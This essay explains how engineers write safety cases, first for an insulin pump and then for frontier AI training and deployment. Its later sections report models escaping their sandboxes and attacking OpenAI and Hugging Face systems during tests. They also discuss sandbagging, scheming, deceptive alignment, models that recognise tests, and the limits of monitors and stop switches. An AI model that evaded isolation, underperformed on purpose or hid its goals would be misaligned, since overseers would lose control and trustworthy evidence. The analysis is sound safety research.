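Everything in the risk argument must play a direct part in the chain of causes that leads to a hazard, and every claim in it must concern a property of the system or its parts. A tester's qualifications do not meet this requirement, because a working limiter will stop the flow even if the tester forged a certificate. The certificate affects whether anyone should believe the test report, so it belongs in the confidence argument. On the diagram, the author marks the relevant place in the risk argument with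 an *assurance claim point*, a label that refers the reader to the confidence argument. An *operational claim point* does the same for conditions of use, so a hospital can find the claims it is responsible for without reading the whole analysis.

Most safety cases mix these arguments together. Hawkins finds that the result is usually large and often rambling, because authors add material "just in case", and that readers struggle to find the core argument about risk. For example, a claim about overdoses might have five supports: the limiter cuts the flow, the supplier holds a quality certificate, the testers had training, they followed the test procedure, and nurses attend a course. Only the first describes anything in the pump that stops insulin, but having five makes the claim look well supported. A reader could easily miss that nobody has argued that the limiter still works when the battery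 is low.

Mixing also hides the difference between losing a control and losing confidence in it. If limiters start to fail, patients are in more danger and the hospital may have to withdraw the pumps. Patients are no less safe if someone loses the testers' training records, but the manufacturer then has weaker evidence that the pumps are safe. The people handling these events need to know which has happened.

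Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, calls a separate confidence argument a mistake. In Rushby's view, the lower claims in each step should together imply the upper one, and a written justification attached to the step should give the reasons for believing it. Any claim the conclusion needs therefore belongs among the premises, and the rest are unnecessary. Hawkins, for example, uses a confidence argument to support the claim that the hazard log is complete. Rushby would instead put "these are the only hazards" beside the claims about the individual hazards, because "the pump is safe" does not follow without it.

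Hawkins's layout makes it easier to see how the pump controls its hazards, while Rushby's makes it harder to forget a premise. An author can get most of both benefits by keeping the details of the confidence argument separate but showing on the main diagram any confidence claim that, if false, would overturn the conclusion. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) also separates risk from confidence, for automated vehicles, and adds further arguments, including one for compliance with the law and another for conformance to voluntary standards. Keeping the legal and standards arguments separate is useful because a manufacturer with a good reason can depart from a voluntary standard but not from a law.

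### The infusion pump, stage by stage

Hawkins proposes a method with six stages:

1. Develop the risk argument by one level.
2. Identify challenges to that level.
3. Choose a response to each challenge.
4. Carry out the responses, then return to stage 1 for the next level.
5. Give the case to people who did not help to write it.
6. Monitor the case in use and update it.

The first stage uses an older procedure of Kelly's. The people writing the argument state a claim, define its terms, choose a strategy, define any new terms it introduces, and write the smaller claims it requires. They repeat this until evidence can support a claim directly. In Hawkins's version, they also stop after every level to challenge what they have just written, treating the claims as proposals that may turn out to be false.

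The pump's hazard log starts with three hazards: blood sugar that falls too low, blood sugar that rises too high, and infection from using the pump. The top claim, that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, therefore rests on three smaller claims, one for each hazard.

In stage 2, the people writing the safety case look for two kinds of challenge. A *rebuttal* is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a record of the failure they said could not happen. An *undercutting* challenge is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as evidence that the test bench was unrealistic, and it leaves open whether the claim is true. They should concentrate on challenges that could seriously damage the case, and at some levels they may find none.

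Hawkins raises four challenges to the top of the pump's safety argument and cites one piece of counter-evidence, a report of allergic reactions to the materials in earlier infusion pumps. There are five possible responses: rebut the challenge, change the system or the risk argument, add a confidence argument, add an operational argument, or require monitoring.

| Challenge | Response | Effect on the pump or its use |
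|---|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as manufactured | Confidence argument about the document's authors, reviews and version control | None, unless the work exposes a mismatch that someone corrects |
| Someone may modify the pump and make it unsafe | Rebuttal, using tests that show the pump to be tamper-proof | None, because the protection was already in the design |
| Hospital staff may use the pump in unplanned ways | Operational argument about the manual, training and audits | Safer use, if the training and audits change what staff do |
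| The hazard log may be incomplete | Confidence argument about the hazard analysis, plus monitoring for new hazards | None until someone acts on a report |
| The log omits allergic reactions | Change to the log and the risk argument | None until the designers add a control |

Only the operational argument comes with measures that could make patients safer straight away. Even there, the training reduces the risk and the argument only describes it. The other responses make the safety case more honest or more convincing. That is worth doing, but a project that measured safety by "challenges closed" would record five successes even though the pump had not changed.

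The allergy shows why. The report was right and the log was wrong, so the team concedes the point when it updates the log, although Hawkins describes the update as a way to rebut the report. The team then adds a fourth claim, that the risk of allergic reactions is adequately addressed, which has no support yet. The designers have to support it in a later round, perhaps by choosing another plastic, which costs far less before the factory has ordered its moulds.

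The allergy also casts doubt on the confidence argument for the log, as any hazard found late would. In Hawkins's version, the argument is that the hazard analysis followed a rigorous and clearly defined process, that experienced people carried it out correctly, and that others reviewed the log thoroughly. All of this could be true and the analysis could still miss a hazard already known from other pumps, so the team ought to find out why it did.

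The argument about the design document has a similar weakness. It relies on process evidence about how the engineers wrote and reviewed the document, but the challenge is about whether the pumps leaving the factory match it. Taking ten finished pumps apart and comparing them with the document would address that challenge more directly.

Some evidence for the operational argument, such as training records and audit reports, won't exist until hospitals use the pump, so at release this part of the case is a plan that someone else has to carry out. Monitoring, however, requires decisions before release. If the case depends on noticing a new kind of motor failure, the engineers have to design the pump to record motor failures. Here the case does change the device, by adding a requirement that the hazard analysis alone might not have produced.

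Hawkins recommends keeping the history of challenges and answers in a separate view so that it doesn't obscure the risk argument. Engineers who later consider a rejected option can then see why the team rejected it. After release, in stage 6, the team responds in the same way to challenges that arise from new incidents, modifications and changes of use. Hawkins illustrates the method only with this simplified pump, so it hasn't yet been shown to work on a large project.

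### Writing the argument after, or during, development

Writing the safety case last has some advantages. The system already exists, all the test results are available, and nobody has to revise the argument each time the design changes. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* reports from experience that this "wrapping up" view is widespread in the car industry. It adds that ISO 26262, the industry's main functional safety standard, allows engineers to revisit earlier work, although its usual V-shaped diagram encourages people to read it as a sequence of steps.

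Teams that write the safety argument late tend to build it around the evidence they have already collected. A team with 10,000 hours of motorway driving will write an argument that relies heavily on it. Had the team written the argument first, it might have discovered that it needed 500 hours on slip roads. By the end of the project, the test track is booked for the next vehicle, and the team is under pressure to explain why the motorway data are enough.

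*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* instead has engineers sketch an argument at the start of every design cycle and revise it with the system. They begin with a general template, fill in its blanks, remove parts that do not apply and add whatever is missing. The paper demonstrates this with an automated truck that carries goods between logistics centres and must not operate in heavy snow. The claim is that the truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, such as when heavy snow starts.

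The template supports this claim with two others: the truck measures the conditions correctly, and it detects when they are outside the permitted range. Both could be true of a truck that detected the snow and kept driving. The paper therefore adds a third claim, that detecting such conditions makes the truck manoeuvre into a state of minimal risk, for example by stopping in a safe place. An engineer who notices this gap during design can still connect the snow detector to the brakes and test the connection. The paper also corrects the template so that the next project does not start with the same gap.

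A team can also resolve a problem with the truck's safety case without making the truck safer. Suppose that in service the truck fails to recognise heavy snow more often than the case allows. The operator could stop running trucks on days when snow is likely, or the manufacturer could improve the sensors, and either would reduce the risk. The team could also decide that its original limit was too strict and raise it. The paper rightly allows for this, because early limits are partly guesses. But raising the limit does not make the truck less likely to drive into a snowstorm, so the team needs a reason for doing so other than that the truck exceeded the old limit.

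### Choosing a design because it is easy to argue for

Engineers can also let the argument influence their choice of design. Graydon, Knight and Strunk (2007), in *Assurance Based Development of Critical Systems*, propose building a system and its assurance case together, so that developers choose the technology for each component based on what they will have to show about it. They can then reserve expensive techniques, such as formal verification, for the components that need them. Graydon and Knight (2009), in *Software Process Synthesis in Assurance Based Development*, add a "success argument", which records why the developers believe the project will produce a system that demonstrably meets its goals, on time and within budget. They used the approach to develop control software for a prototype artificial heart pump. A team that writes such an argument can discover in the first month that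 nothing in its plan will produce evidence for an important claim.

In *DesCert*, Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) state the idea as a rule that designers should avoid features that lack "efficient arguments". An argument is efficient if a sceptical reviewer can easily find its flaws by examining one step at a time, without testing or analysing the complete system. It need not be shorter or more persuasive than other arguments.

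Their main example concerns programs that share a computer and must not interfere with one another. The team could analyse how each program uses memory, but with ten programs there are 90 ways for one to interfere with another, and adding an eleventh creates 20 more. Alternatively, they could use a *separation kernel*, a small piece of software that keeps all the programs apart. They would then have to show that the kernel works and that they have configured it correctly, however many programs there are. Other products can use the same kernel, so their developers can share the work of checking it, and everyone who relies on the kernel would learn from a failure in any of those products. The drawback is that an undetected flaw in the kernel could remove the separation between all ten programs.

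An efficient argument can also show designers which numbers matter. In another example from Shankar and colleagues, a thermostat has to keep a room above a minimum temperature. It switches the heater on when the measured temperature falls to a certain margin above the minimum. Reading the sensor can take 0.1 seconds, sending the reading another 0.1 and responding to it 0.5, so the room may go on cooling for 0.7 seconds. If the heater then takes effect at once, the designers need

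margin ≥ sensor error + fastest cooling rate × 0.7 seconds

With a sensor error of 0.5 °C and a cooling rate of 0.1 °C per second (both invented), the margin must be at least 0.57 °C. The calculation works only because the software architecture in *DesCert* sets an upper limit on each delay. If messages usually arrived quickly but could occasionally be delayed indefinitely, no margin would be large enough. The designers would learn this when they tried to write the argument, and could choose another architecture.

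Shankar and colleagues applied the approach to a fail-safe module for a small drone. They had not yet certified the translation between two of their central tools, and they did not seriously attempt the costly process of qualifying the tools for use in certification. They also needed more data on certification costs before they could measure how much an efficient argument saves. The approach relies on reusable tools for much of the proof, and most of the tools in this project still needed assurance of their own.

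### When the safer design is harder to demonstrate

Designing for a simple safety argument usually favours simple, predictable systems, which are often but not always safer. An aircraft's controls must behave differently in slow flight near the ground and in fast flight through thin air. A single program that adapts to the conditions could handle both. Rushby explains that aviation authorities consider such programs too unpredictable, so an aircraft may instead use as many as 30 separately certified control laws, with complex rules for switching smoothly between them. The authorities' caution has some basis, since adaptive control contributed to the fatal crash of an X-15, an American experimental rocket plane. However, the rules for switching between 30 laws can also contain mistakes.

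In this example with invented figures, a regulator must choose between two insulin pumps. One follows a fixed schedule, and its makers can show that it causes at most one dangerous overdose in 5,000 days of use. The other adjusts the dose to the patient's blood sugar, and its makers can show only that it causes at most one in 1,000. If the true rates are one in 10,000 for the fixed pump and one in 50,000 for the adaptive pump, a regulator who relies on the demonstrated figures will choose the fixed pump, and patients will suffer five times as many overdoses as they would have with the adaptive one.

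The regulator doesn't know the true rates, however, and the adaptive pump might cause an overdose every 1,000 days. Preferring the pump with better evidence is reasonable until someone can tell these possibilities apart. The manufacturer should not drop the adaptive design without mentioning it, because an ALARP claim has to cover the rejected options. "We could not show that it was safe" is a different reason for rejecting a design from "it was more dangerous", and the first can justify a small supervised trial to collect the missing evidence.

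Sometimes a team can have both. In what Rushby calls the *simplex architecture*, a sophisticated component normally controls the system, while a simple monitor watches for signs of danger and hands over to a cruder backup that is easier to assure. The adaptive program could set the insulin dose, with a simple limiter to take over if the dose became dangerous. The argument about overdoses would then depend mainly on the monitor and the limiter. For a component with a monitor, the chance of a dangerous failure each time the system has to act is at most

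P(the main component fails) × P(the monitor is faulty)

If the adaptive program fails once in 1,000 times and the engineers are 99% confident that the monitor has no faults, the estimated chance that both fail is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. This calculation does not assume independent failures, as multiplying the failure rates of two sensors would, because the 99% is confidence that the monitor never fails in the relevant way. That confidence is plausible only if the monitor is very simple.

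The arrangement needs a safe state to fall back on. A limiter that stops the insulin prevents an overdose, but stopping it for too long lets the patient's blood sugar rise too high, which is another of the pump's hazards. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447. The autopilot detected the problem and handed control to the pilots, as intended, but one of them misread the situation and stalled the aircraft, killing everyone on board. Rushby points out that without reliable airspeed data nobody could guarantee the safety of an automatic backup either.

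### Designers as authors and outsiders as critics

If the argument is to influence the design, designers have to help write it, since they know how the system works and can change it. They may also be the worst people to judge the argument. Someone who spent a year on the limiter will probably think of reasons it works more readily than ways it could fail. This is *confirmation bias*, which is prominent in the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's criticisms of safety cases. Writing the argument early does not remove this bias and may even strengthen it, because the designers have longer to get used to their own reasoning.

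Making authors challenge their own work, as Hawkins does in stage 2, should catch some mistakes while they are easy to correct, but it will not catch an assumption that everyone on the team shares. Hawkins's independent reviewers can be colleagues from elsewhere in the organisation or outsiders such as auditors, customers and regulators, as long as they did not help develop the case. They may know of incidents involving other products, and they are more likely to notice what the authors never wrote down because it seemed obvious. Rushby recommends several reviewers with different points of view, who look for anything that would defeat the argument.

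Aviation requires more independent checking of software whose failure would be worse. For software that could cause a catastrophe, the DO-178C guidelines set 71 objectives, and people independent of the developers must check 33 of them. For software whose failure would be "major", two levels lower, the figures are 62 and 8. By 2017 investigators had traced no aircraft accident or serious incident to a flaw in software development, although some had involved flawed specifications, which come under other guidelines. Rushby admits that nobody can explain well why DO-178C works, so this record cannot show how much the independent checks contributed.

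Independent reviewers know less about the system than its designers do, and if they arrive only at the end, they will find problems when the designers can no longer do much about them. It is better to bring them in at several milestones, especially just before decisions that are expensive to reverse. For the pump, a reviewer with experience of skin allergies would be most useful before the designers choose the plastic.

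Reviewers who suggest a better limiter early in the design then have a stake in it, so someone else should review that part. Bloomfield and Rushby give developers and assessors different tasks. Developers build a safe system and a true and convincing case for it, and assessors check that the developers have done both. Assessors do not rebuild the case, but they may commission their own analyses, using different methods, which can produce evidence that the developers would never have looked for.

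### Deciding that the argument is complete enough

A team looking for challenges to its argument needs a way to decide when to stop. Rushby takes a test from epistemology, the study of knowledge. The argument is complete when it is *indefeasible*, meaning that its authors and reviewers have considered everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that they cannot imagine any new information that would change their conclusion.

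A belief can be true and have some support but still fail the test. In Bertrand Russell's example, Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Learning that the clock had stopped would have removed her reason for believing it was two. A pump team that relies on a flow meter without checking its calibration is in the same position, even if the pump is safe.

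Bloomfield and Rushby apply the test through a record of *defeaters*, which are specific doubts attached to parts of the argument. The team can refute a defeater, change the argument or the system to deal with it, or accept it as a residual doubt. Until someone has investigated a defeater, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported. The team must identify the credible doubts and have good reason to think that any left over would not change the decision. For example, it can accept uncertainty about whether the pump's display will fade after ten years if the hospital replaces pumps after five.

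A reviewer should check that nothing is missing from a safety argument before paying attention to any overall probability for its top claim, because removing support can raise that probability. One method calculates it by multiplying together the confidence in each item at the bottom of the argument. Twenty items at 99% each give 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Deleting ten of them raises the result to about 90%, although the argument has lost half its support. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this and reply that the remaining claims would usually no longer imply the conclusion. They have since stopped recommending the calculation for general use.

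The test is hard to meet because it concerns information that nobody has yet. Before the allergy report arrived, the pump's developers might have said sincerely that they couldn't imagine anything that would overturn their case. What people can imagine depends on who they are and how hard they try, so it helps to bring in new reviewers and to record what each review finds. If three successive groups raise six serious challenges, then two, then none, the team has some reason to think that few remain. The team could strengthen this evidence by planting a flaw in the argument to see whether the last group finds it.

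Rushby also recognises that the test assumes a predictable system in a predictable world. Traditional aircraft come close, because engineers understand very well how air flows over a wing, and pilots and controllers follow strict procedures. A self-driving car relies on an opaque vision system and shares the road with people who may do almost anything. Rushby would still ask developers to consider everything that could go wrong, but would accept weaker evidence or a more modest claim. For example, a car could use a map to predict that it should see a petrol station on the left, then check whether its vision system reports one. A successful check shows that the vision system is working to some extent, but it doesn't show that the car would see a child beside the petrol pumps, and the safety case must not imply that it does.

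For less dangerous systems, Rushby would let developers run fewer tests, but not drop a claim that the conclusion depends on. If a team cannot support such a claim, it can narrow the conclusion instead. For example, the pump's makers may be unable to rule out unknown allergies in everyone who might wear it at home for years. But they may be able to argue that 20 patients can safely wear it for a week in a hospital where a nurse checks their skin every day.

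## Safety cases for training, internal use and release of frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models. Early proposals for frontier AI safety cases were mainly about whether to release a model. In 2026, unreleased models broke into another company's systems during testing, and their developer now says training needs something close to a safety case too.

### A proposal aimed at release

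*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers write a safety case before a major decision, have someone independent review it, and give it to the people who decide, such as the board or a regulator. Reviewers would assume the model is unsafe unless the case convinces them otherwise. The proposal mentions training runs, but its main example is deployment.

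It divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and sketches each for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use. The scope describes the model, its safeguards and who has access. It also allows for some improvement after release, including a year's expected progress in prompting and in the software built around the model. Once the model improves by more than that, the developer needs a new case.

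The objective in the sketch is to keep the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in 10 million per year. Nobody could demonstrate this by watching the model in use, because by the earlier calculation for clean test runs, that would take about 30 million years without such an event.

The sketch relies instead on an *inability argument*, that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. Experts choose "red lines", levels of dangerous capability that the model must not reach, and testers check that it stays below them. But the objective is a probability, so someone still has to explain why a model below every red line has less than a one-in-10-million chance of causing the disaster. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration, and expect early cases to use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk.

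Many developers already have a safety framework, a company-wide policy that sets such thresholds and the precautions that go with them. A safety case must show that the developer followed its framework and also justify the framework itself, including the choice of thresholds.

Inability arguments stop working when models become capable enough. Developers then have to argue that other measures would prevent the harm (*control*), that the model reliably refrains from it (*trustworthiness*), or that other AI systems have verified that it will refrain (*deference*). In 2024 Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for supporting any of these arguments. Inability arguments may already have stopped working for cyberattacks. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might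 have reached "Critical", a threshold in the company's framework. A model that has reached this threshold is too capable of cyberattacks for an inability argument to work.

### Why training needs its own case

A model can cause harm before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity evaluations in which the company reduced its models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had instructed them to target it.

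A safety case for release would not have covered these models, because they were still being tested. The incident also complicates the distinction between assessment and design. Testing a flow limiter on a bench endangers no patients, but an evaluation that lets a capable model attack computers is itself hazardous, so it needs design measures and a safety argument before it starts.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, addressed part of this problem by requiring safeguards during development for any model that reached the Critical threshold, whatever the plans for release. At the lower High threshold, it only held back deployment until the company had sufficiently reduced the risks. Such rules depend on knowing when a model reaches a threshold, which can happen between tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies its process for assessing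 and reducing risk to externally deployed models, but only in some cases to models used internally.

Training also differs from release because the model is still changing. A release case can specify the exact version that the public will use, but a training run produces a long series of versions, so a test result may be out of date within days. Many of the release tests also do not exist yet, because their designers need to know which tools and safeguards the finished model will have.

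In the safety case for a training run, developers can therefore argue that the computing environment will contain whatever model emerges, up to a stated level of capability, and that staff would notice dangerous behaviour and stop the run in time. They can't argue that the finished model will be safe. They have to show that hazards are under control from the first day of training, whereas a preliminary case for an insulin pump covers a design that can't yet hurt anyone.

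### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that the guidelines appeared during a pause in training OpenAI's newest models.

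A more detailed Chinese account, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, goes through the guidelines item by item. They mix things that reduce risk with things that help people judge it:

| Item | Design measure or evidence | Claim it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing training data and repairing faulty training tasks | Design measure, once someone corrects the faults | Training seldom rewards the model for cheating |
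| Tracking whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour | Evidence | Test results reflect how the model behaves when it is not being tested |
| Several layers of isolation around the model | Design measure | A misbehaving model cannot reach outside systems |
| Continual attempts by testers to break the isolation | Evidence, and a reason for repairs | The isolation withstands the attacks that testers have tried |
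| Tamper-proof records of what models did | A source of evidence | Investigators can reconstruct an incident |
| Automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time | Design measure | Detected misbehaviour does not continue because staff missed an alert |
| A dissent report by someone from another team | Evidence about the argument | The training team has answered the objections that a critic found |
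| A veto for each senior reviewer | Design measure | No run goes ahead against a reviewer's judgement |
| Safety in managers' performance reviews | Design measure, but an indirect one | Managers have a reason to act on warnings |
| Experiments to find the cause of an incident | Evidence | The developer knows why the model misbehaved |
| Tracing later uses of a misaligned model | Design measure, if removal follows | The developer can undo the effects of bad outputs |

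Each design measure needs its own evidence. The head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto a run, but a veto reduces risk only if they are willing to use it. If they approve 50 runs and block none, that could mean either that all 50 were safe enough or that nobody was willing to stop one. Performance reviews could backfire by giving managers a motive to classify incidents as minor. The automatic pause is much easier to check, because staff can send a false priority alert, leave it unanswered and see whether the run stops.

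The dissent report, to which the training team must respond, resembles the independent criticism that Hawkins recommends. But the critic works for the same company and may share its assumptions. The guidelines partly address this problem by giving auditors enough access to check the documentation, and by requiring the company to publish its findings after investigating a serious incident.

### Research, internal use and release

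OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out different measures for research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a review before a model moves from one phase to the next. During research, the company contains models in isolated computing environments called sandboxes. For internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) and closely monitors its behaviour. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse and large-scale misalignment.

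Moving to the next phase can remove a control, as when the automated cars lost their safety drivers. For internal use, the strict isolation of the research phase has to be relaxed because staff want the model to work on real code and data. Every hazard that isolation controlled then needs another control. Release adds users the developer does not know, some of whom will try to misuse the model, so a case for internal use that relied on staff being honest and trained could not support release.

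The Japanese report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes some of OpenAI's safety measures for the research phase. Models train without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

Before those 35 seconds begin, someone has to notice the problem and decide to give the order. Suppose 1,000 agents each take one action every ten seconds. They would take 3,500 actions in 35 seconds. If staff had 30 minutes to acknowledge an alert and nobody did, the agents would take 180,000 actions before the automatic pause began. The 30 minutes and the number of agents are invented. A developer who claims to be able to stop a run in time therefore needs evidence about detection and decision-making as well as about the switch.

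For internal use, OpenAI describes a monitor that follows a model's whole session and can pause it and alert the user. Before redeploying a model that had misbehaved, the company replayed a small set of the incidents with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and reviewers judged all the missed ones to be of low severity.

The monitor is a design measure, and the replay is evidence of how well it catches known kinds of misbehaviour. The replay can't show how often the monitor would miss an unfamiliar kind, because the replayed set contains only incidents that somebody had already noticed. The user can also let the model continue after an alert, so the safety case needs evidence that users can tell a false alarm from a real one.

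### What other developers publish

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, as Feakins and colleagues note. Google DeepMind has also published a complete argument about one hazard for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic publishes risk reports on sabotage by its models, and METR, an independent evaluator, has reviewed at least two of them, one from summer 2025 and one on Claude Opus 4.6.

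A risk report estimates how much danger there is, whereas a safety case argues that the danger is acceptable. Some researchers prefer risk reports because an author who sets out to argue for safety may stop looking for problems. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* describes this bias, but also notes that writing a safety case forces researchers to make their assumptions explicit. A risk report can be biased too, if its author chooses tests that a dangerous model would pass. A reviewer should apply the evidence test to both kinds of document.

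### Careful development and behaviour at release

Feakins and colleagues argue that research on frontier AI safety cases has borrowed the name from safety engineering but left out much of its method. They list 13 research papers and company policies, and find that this literature mostly treats a model as safe because the developer can't find anything wrong with it at release. An aerospace safety case would also explain how decisions throughout development had made harm less likely.

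Their alternative starts from the claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. For each hazard, it makes separate claims about development, deployment and what happens after deployment.

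For weapons, developers trace the hazard to dangerous information in the training data, which are too vast for them to remove it all. They can train the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, but this method is imperfect, so they also train the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. They then record the remaining risk and any side effects, such as a model learning from human feedback to flatter its users. A named risk owner decides whether to accept the side effects.

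Feakins and colleagues also criticise a proposal by Hilton and colleagues for a separate "pretraining safety case", because it would split up decisions that affect one another. In one of their examples, a new model architecture might perform better but make the model's written reasoning harder to follow. Training could be as well contained as before, so a case that covered only training would not reveal a problem. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning after release would be much less useful. A single safety case can avoid this gap if it labels every claim with its phase and links each claim to the later ones that depend on it.

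The best reply to Feakins and colleagues is that careful development is only process evidence, so developers must still test how the model behaves. This matters more for AI than for aircraft, because a developer who removes documents from the training data can't calculate the effect on the model's behavior the way an engineer can calculate how much a thicker spar strengthens a wing. For example, a safety case that cited Anthropic's training on near-copies of its blackmail and sabotage tests as evidence would have been wrong, even though the training looked like a sensible precaution.

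But tests at release miss rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in a million uses, a team that runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a service with 10 million uses a day would produce about ten such failures daily. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, noticed this problem by thinking about how to write safety cases. Deception makes the problem worse. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases* points out that even if there is an 80% chance that models are not scheming against their developers, it may be very hard to find out whether a particular model is. The developer can then claim only an 80% chance of safety, even when the model is in fact harmless.

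Feakins and colleagues are therefore right that good behaviour at release is not enough to justify deployment, and their critics are right that a record of careful decisions cannot replace tests. The most useful evidence connects those decisions to tests of their effects. For example, to support a claim about filtering the training data, a developer could train two small models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and compare how much each can help with dangerous tasks. If only the filtered model is unable to help, the developer has reason to think that filtering works, even for requests that no tester has tried. A low score at release is weaker evidence, because the model might have the knowledge but refuse to share it, in which case a clever prompt could extract it. The developer would still have to test the large model, since filtering might work less well there.

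At least one proposed safety case already uses training as evidence. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns a model trained through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. It makes four claims: that the model has become good at debating, that good debating implies that it is mostly honest, that it will not become much less honest during deployment, and that the deployment setting can tolerate some errors. The second claim connects training to behaviour. If researchers could establish it, a record of training would be much stronger evidence than a record of effort. The paper lists this among the open research problems that researchers would have to solve to make the argument compelling.

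### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind has published a safety case claiming that Gemini 2.5 Pro, its 2025 model, cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The company argues that a model could do so only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had *situational awareness*, meaning knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. It uses tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

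The argument has some redundancy, because it holds if the model lacks either ability. If someone were 90% confident that the model lacked each ability, and errors in the two judgements were independent, they could be 99% confident that it lacked at least one. But *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests, could make both judgements wrong at once, and the combined confidence could then be as low as 90%.

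*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review of this argument from outside the company. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They first read the case separately and noted their concerns, so that they would not influence one another. They then analysed its scope and logic, built their own model of the system, and identified four ways an AI model used inside the company could cause severe harm. Finally, they weighed the evidence and wrote three *counter-cases*, structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment.

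They found that several things a decision-maker would need were missing:

- The case did not state its purpose. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used it to decide on deployment or had written it as research.
- It did not define the system. "AI model" could mean the language model alone, or the model with memory, tools and safeguards.
- It did not define the environment. "Internal deployment" could mean one research team or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail.
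- It did not define severe harm, so the reviewers adopted their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion.
- It came with no published hazard analysis or derived safety requirements.
- It listed doubts about its own argument, but did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable.

The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither event involved concealment. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike is a clear counterexample by their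 definition. Both events were accidents, whereas the safety case concerns deliberate harm, but they still weaken the premise because a model trying to do damage might need to get only one bad change past ordinary checks.

The tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on the chosen tasks, and weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in deployment. The reviewers reached these judgements by comparing likelihoods, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. The exercise helped them think about the evidence, but they did not find the resulting ratings directly useful. They avoided giving numbers because the inputs were so subjective.

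One counter-case, which supports Feakins and colleagues, is that tests of a model cannot by themselves justify deploying a system capable of severe harm, and that a developer must also provide evidence about its processes and organisation. Another finding is that a safety case would miss some risks if it considered only the harm that the present model could complete by itself. That model could weaken a company's safeguards, or staff could come to rely on it too heavily, and a later model could exploit the weakness.

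The review has limits too. The team applied the standards for a deployment decision to a document that may have been research. It also set out to show that the system was unsafe, an approach Leveson recommends to counter the authors' bias. The team had little contact with Google DeepMind, so some of the missing items may exist inside the company. Robin Bloomfield, a team member, helped to develop the review method, so the team's favourable view of it is not independent.

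### Deciding when a case expires

Barrett and colleagues ask developers to say how long a safety case remains valid, justify that period, and state what observed behaviour would invalidate the case sooner. This is urgent for an inability argument because the developer usually tries to make its models more capable, and some of the relevant capabilities, such as situational awareness, make an AI assistant more useful.

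Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level of capability. If a model stays below the alert, the company assumes that no model developed before the next regular test will reach the dangerous level. Suppose the dangerous level is a score of 80, the alert is at 60, and scores have risen by at most 5 points a month. The margin lasts at least four months, so testing every three months is frequent enough. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, the margin lasts only two months, and a model could reach the dangerous level before the next test. A safety case that relies on such a threshold should therefore state the assumed rate of progress and treat faster progress as a reason to test again immediately.

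Other events should also trigger a review, such as giving the model new tools or a longer memory, or letting more teams use it. Buhl and colleagues suggest tracking the figures a case relies on, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests, and updating the case when someone finds a new way around the safeguards. Under OpenAI's guidelines, if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case for a training run, such as a new security flaw, the company should immediately carry out a plan to pause all the affected runs. Without such a rule, training could continue for weeks while people rewrote the case.

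External review will have to become faster to keep up. Barrett and colleagues needed four person-months for a single round, without an exchange of replies. They think closer contact with the developer would have let them reject the case early and ask for the missing information before continuing. A developer could save much of that time by supplying the system definition and hazard analysis at the start.

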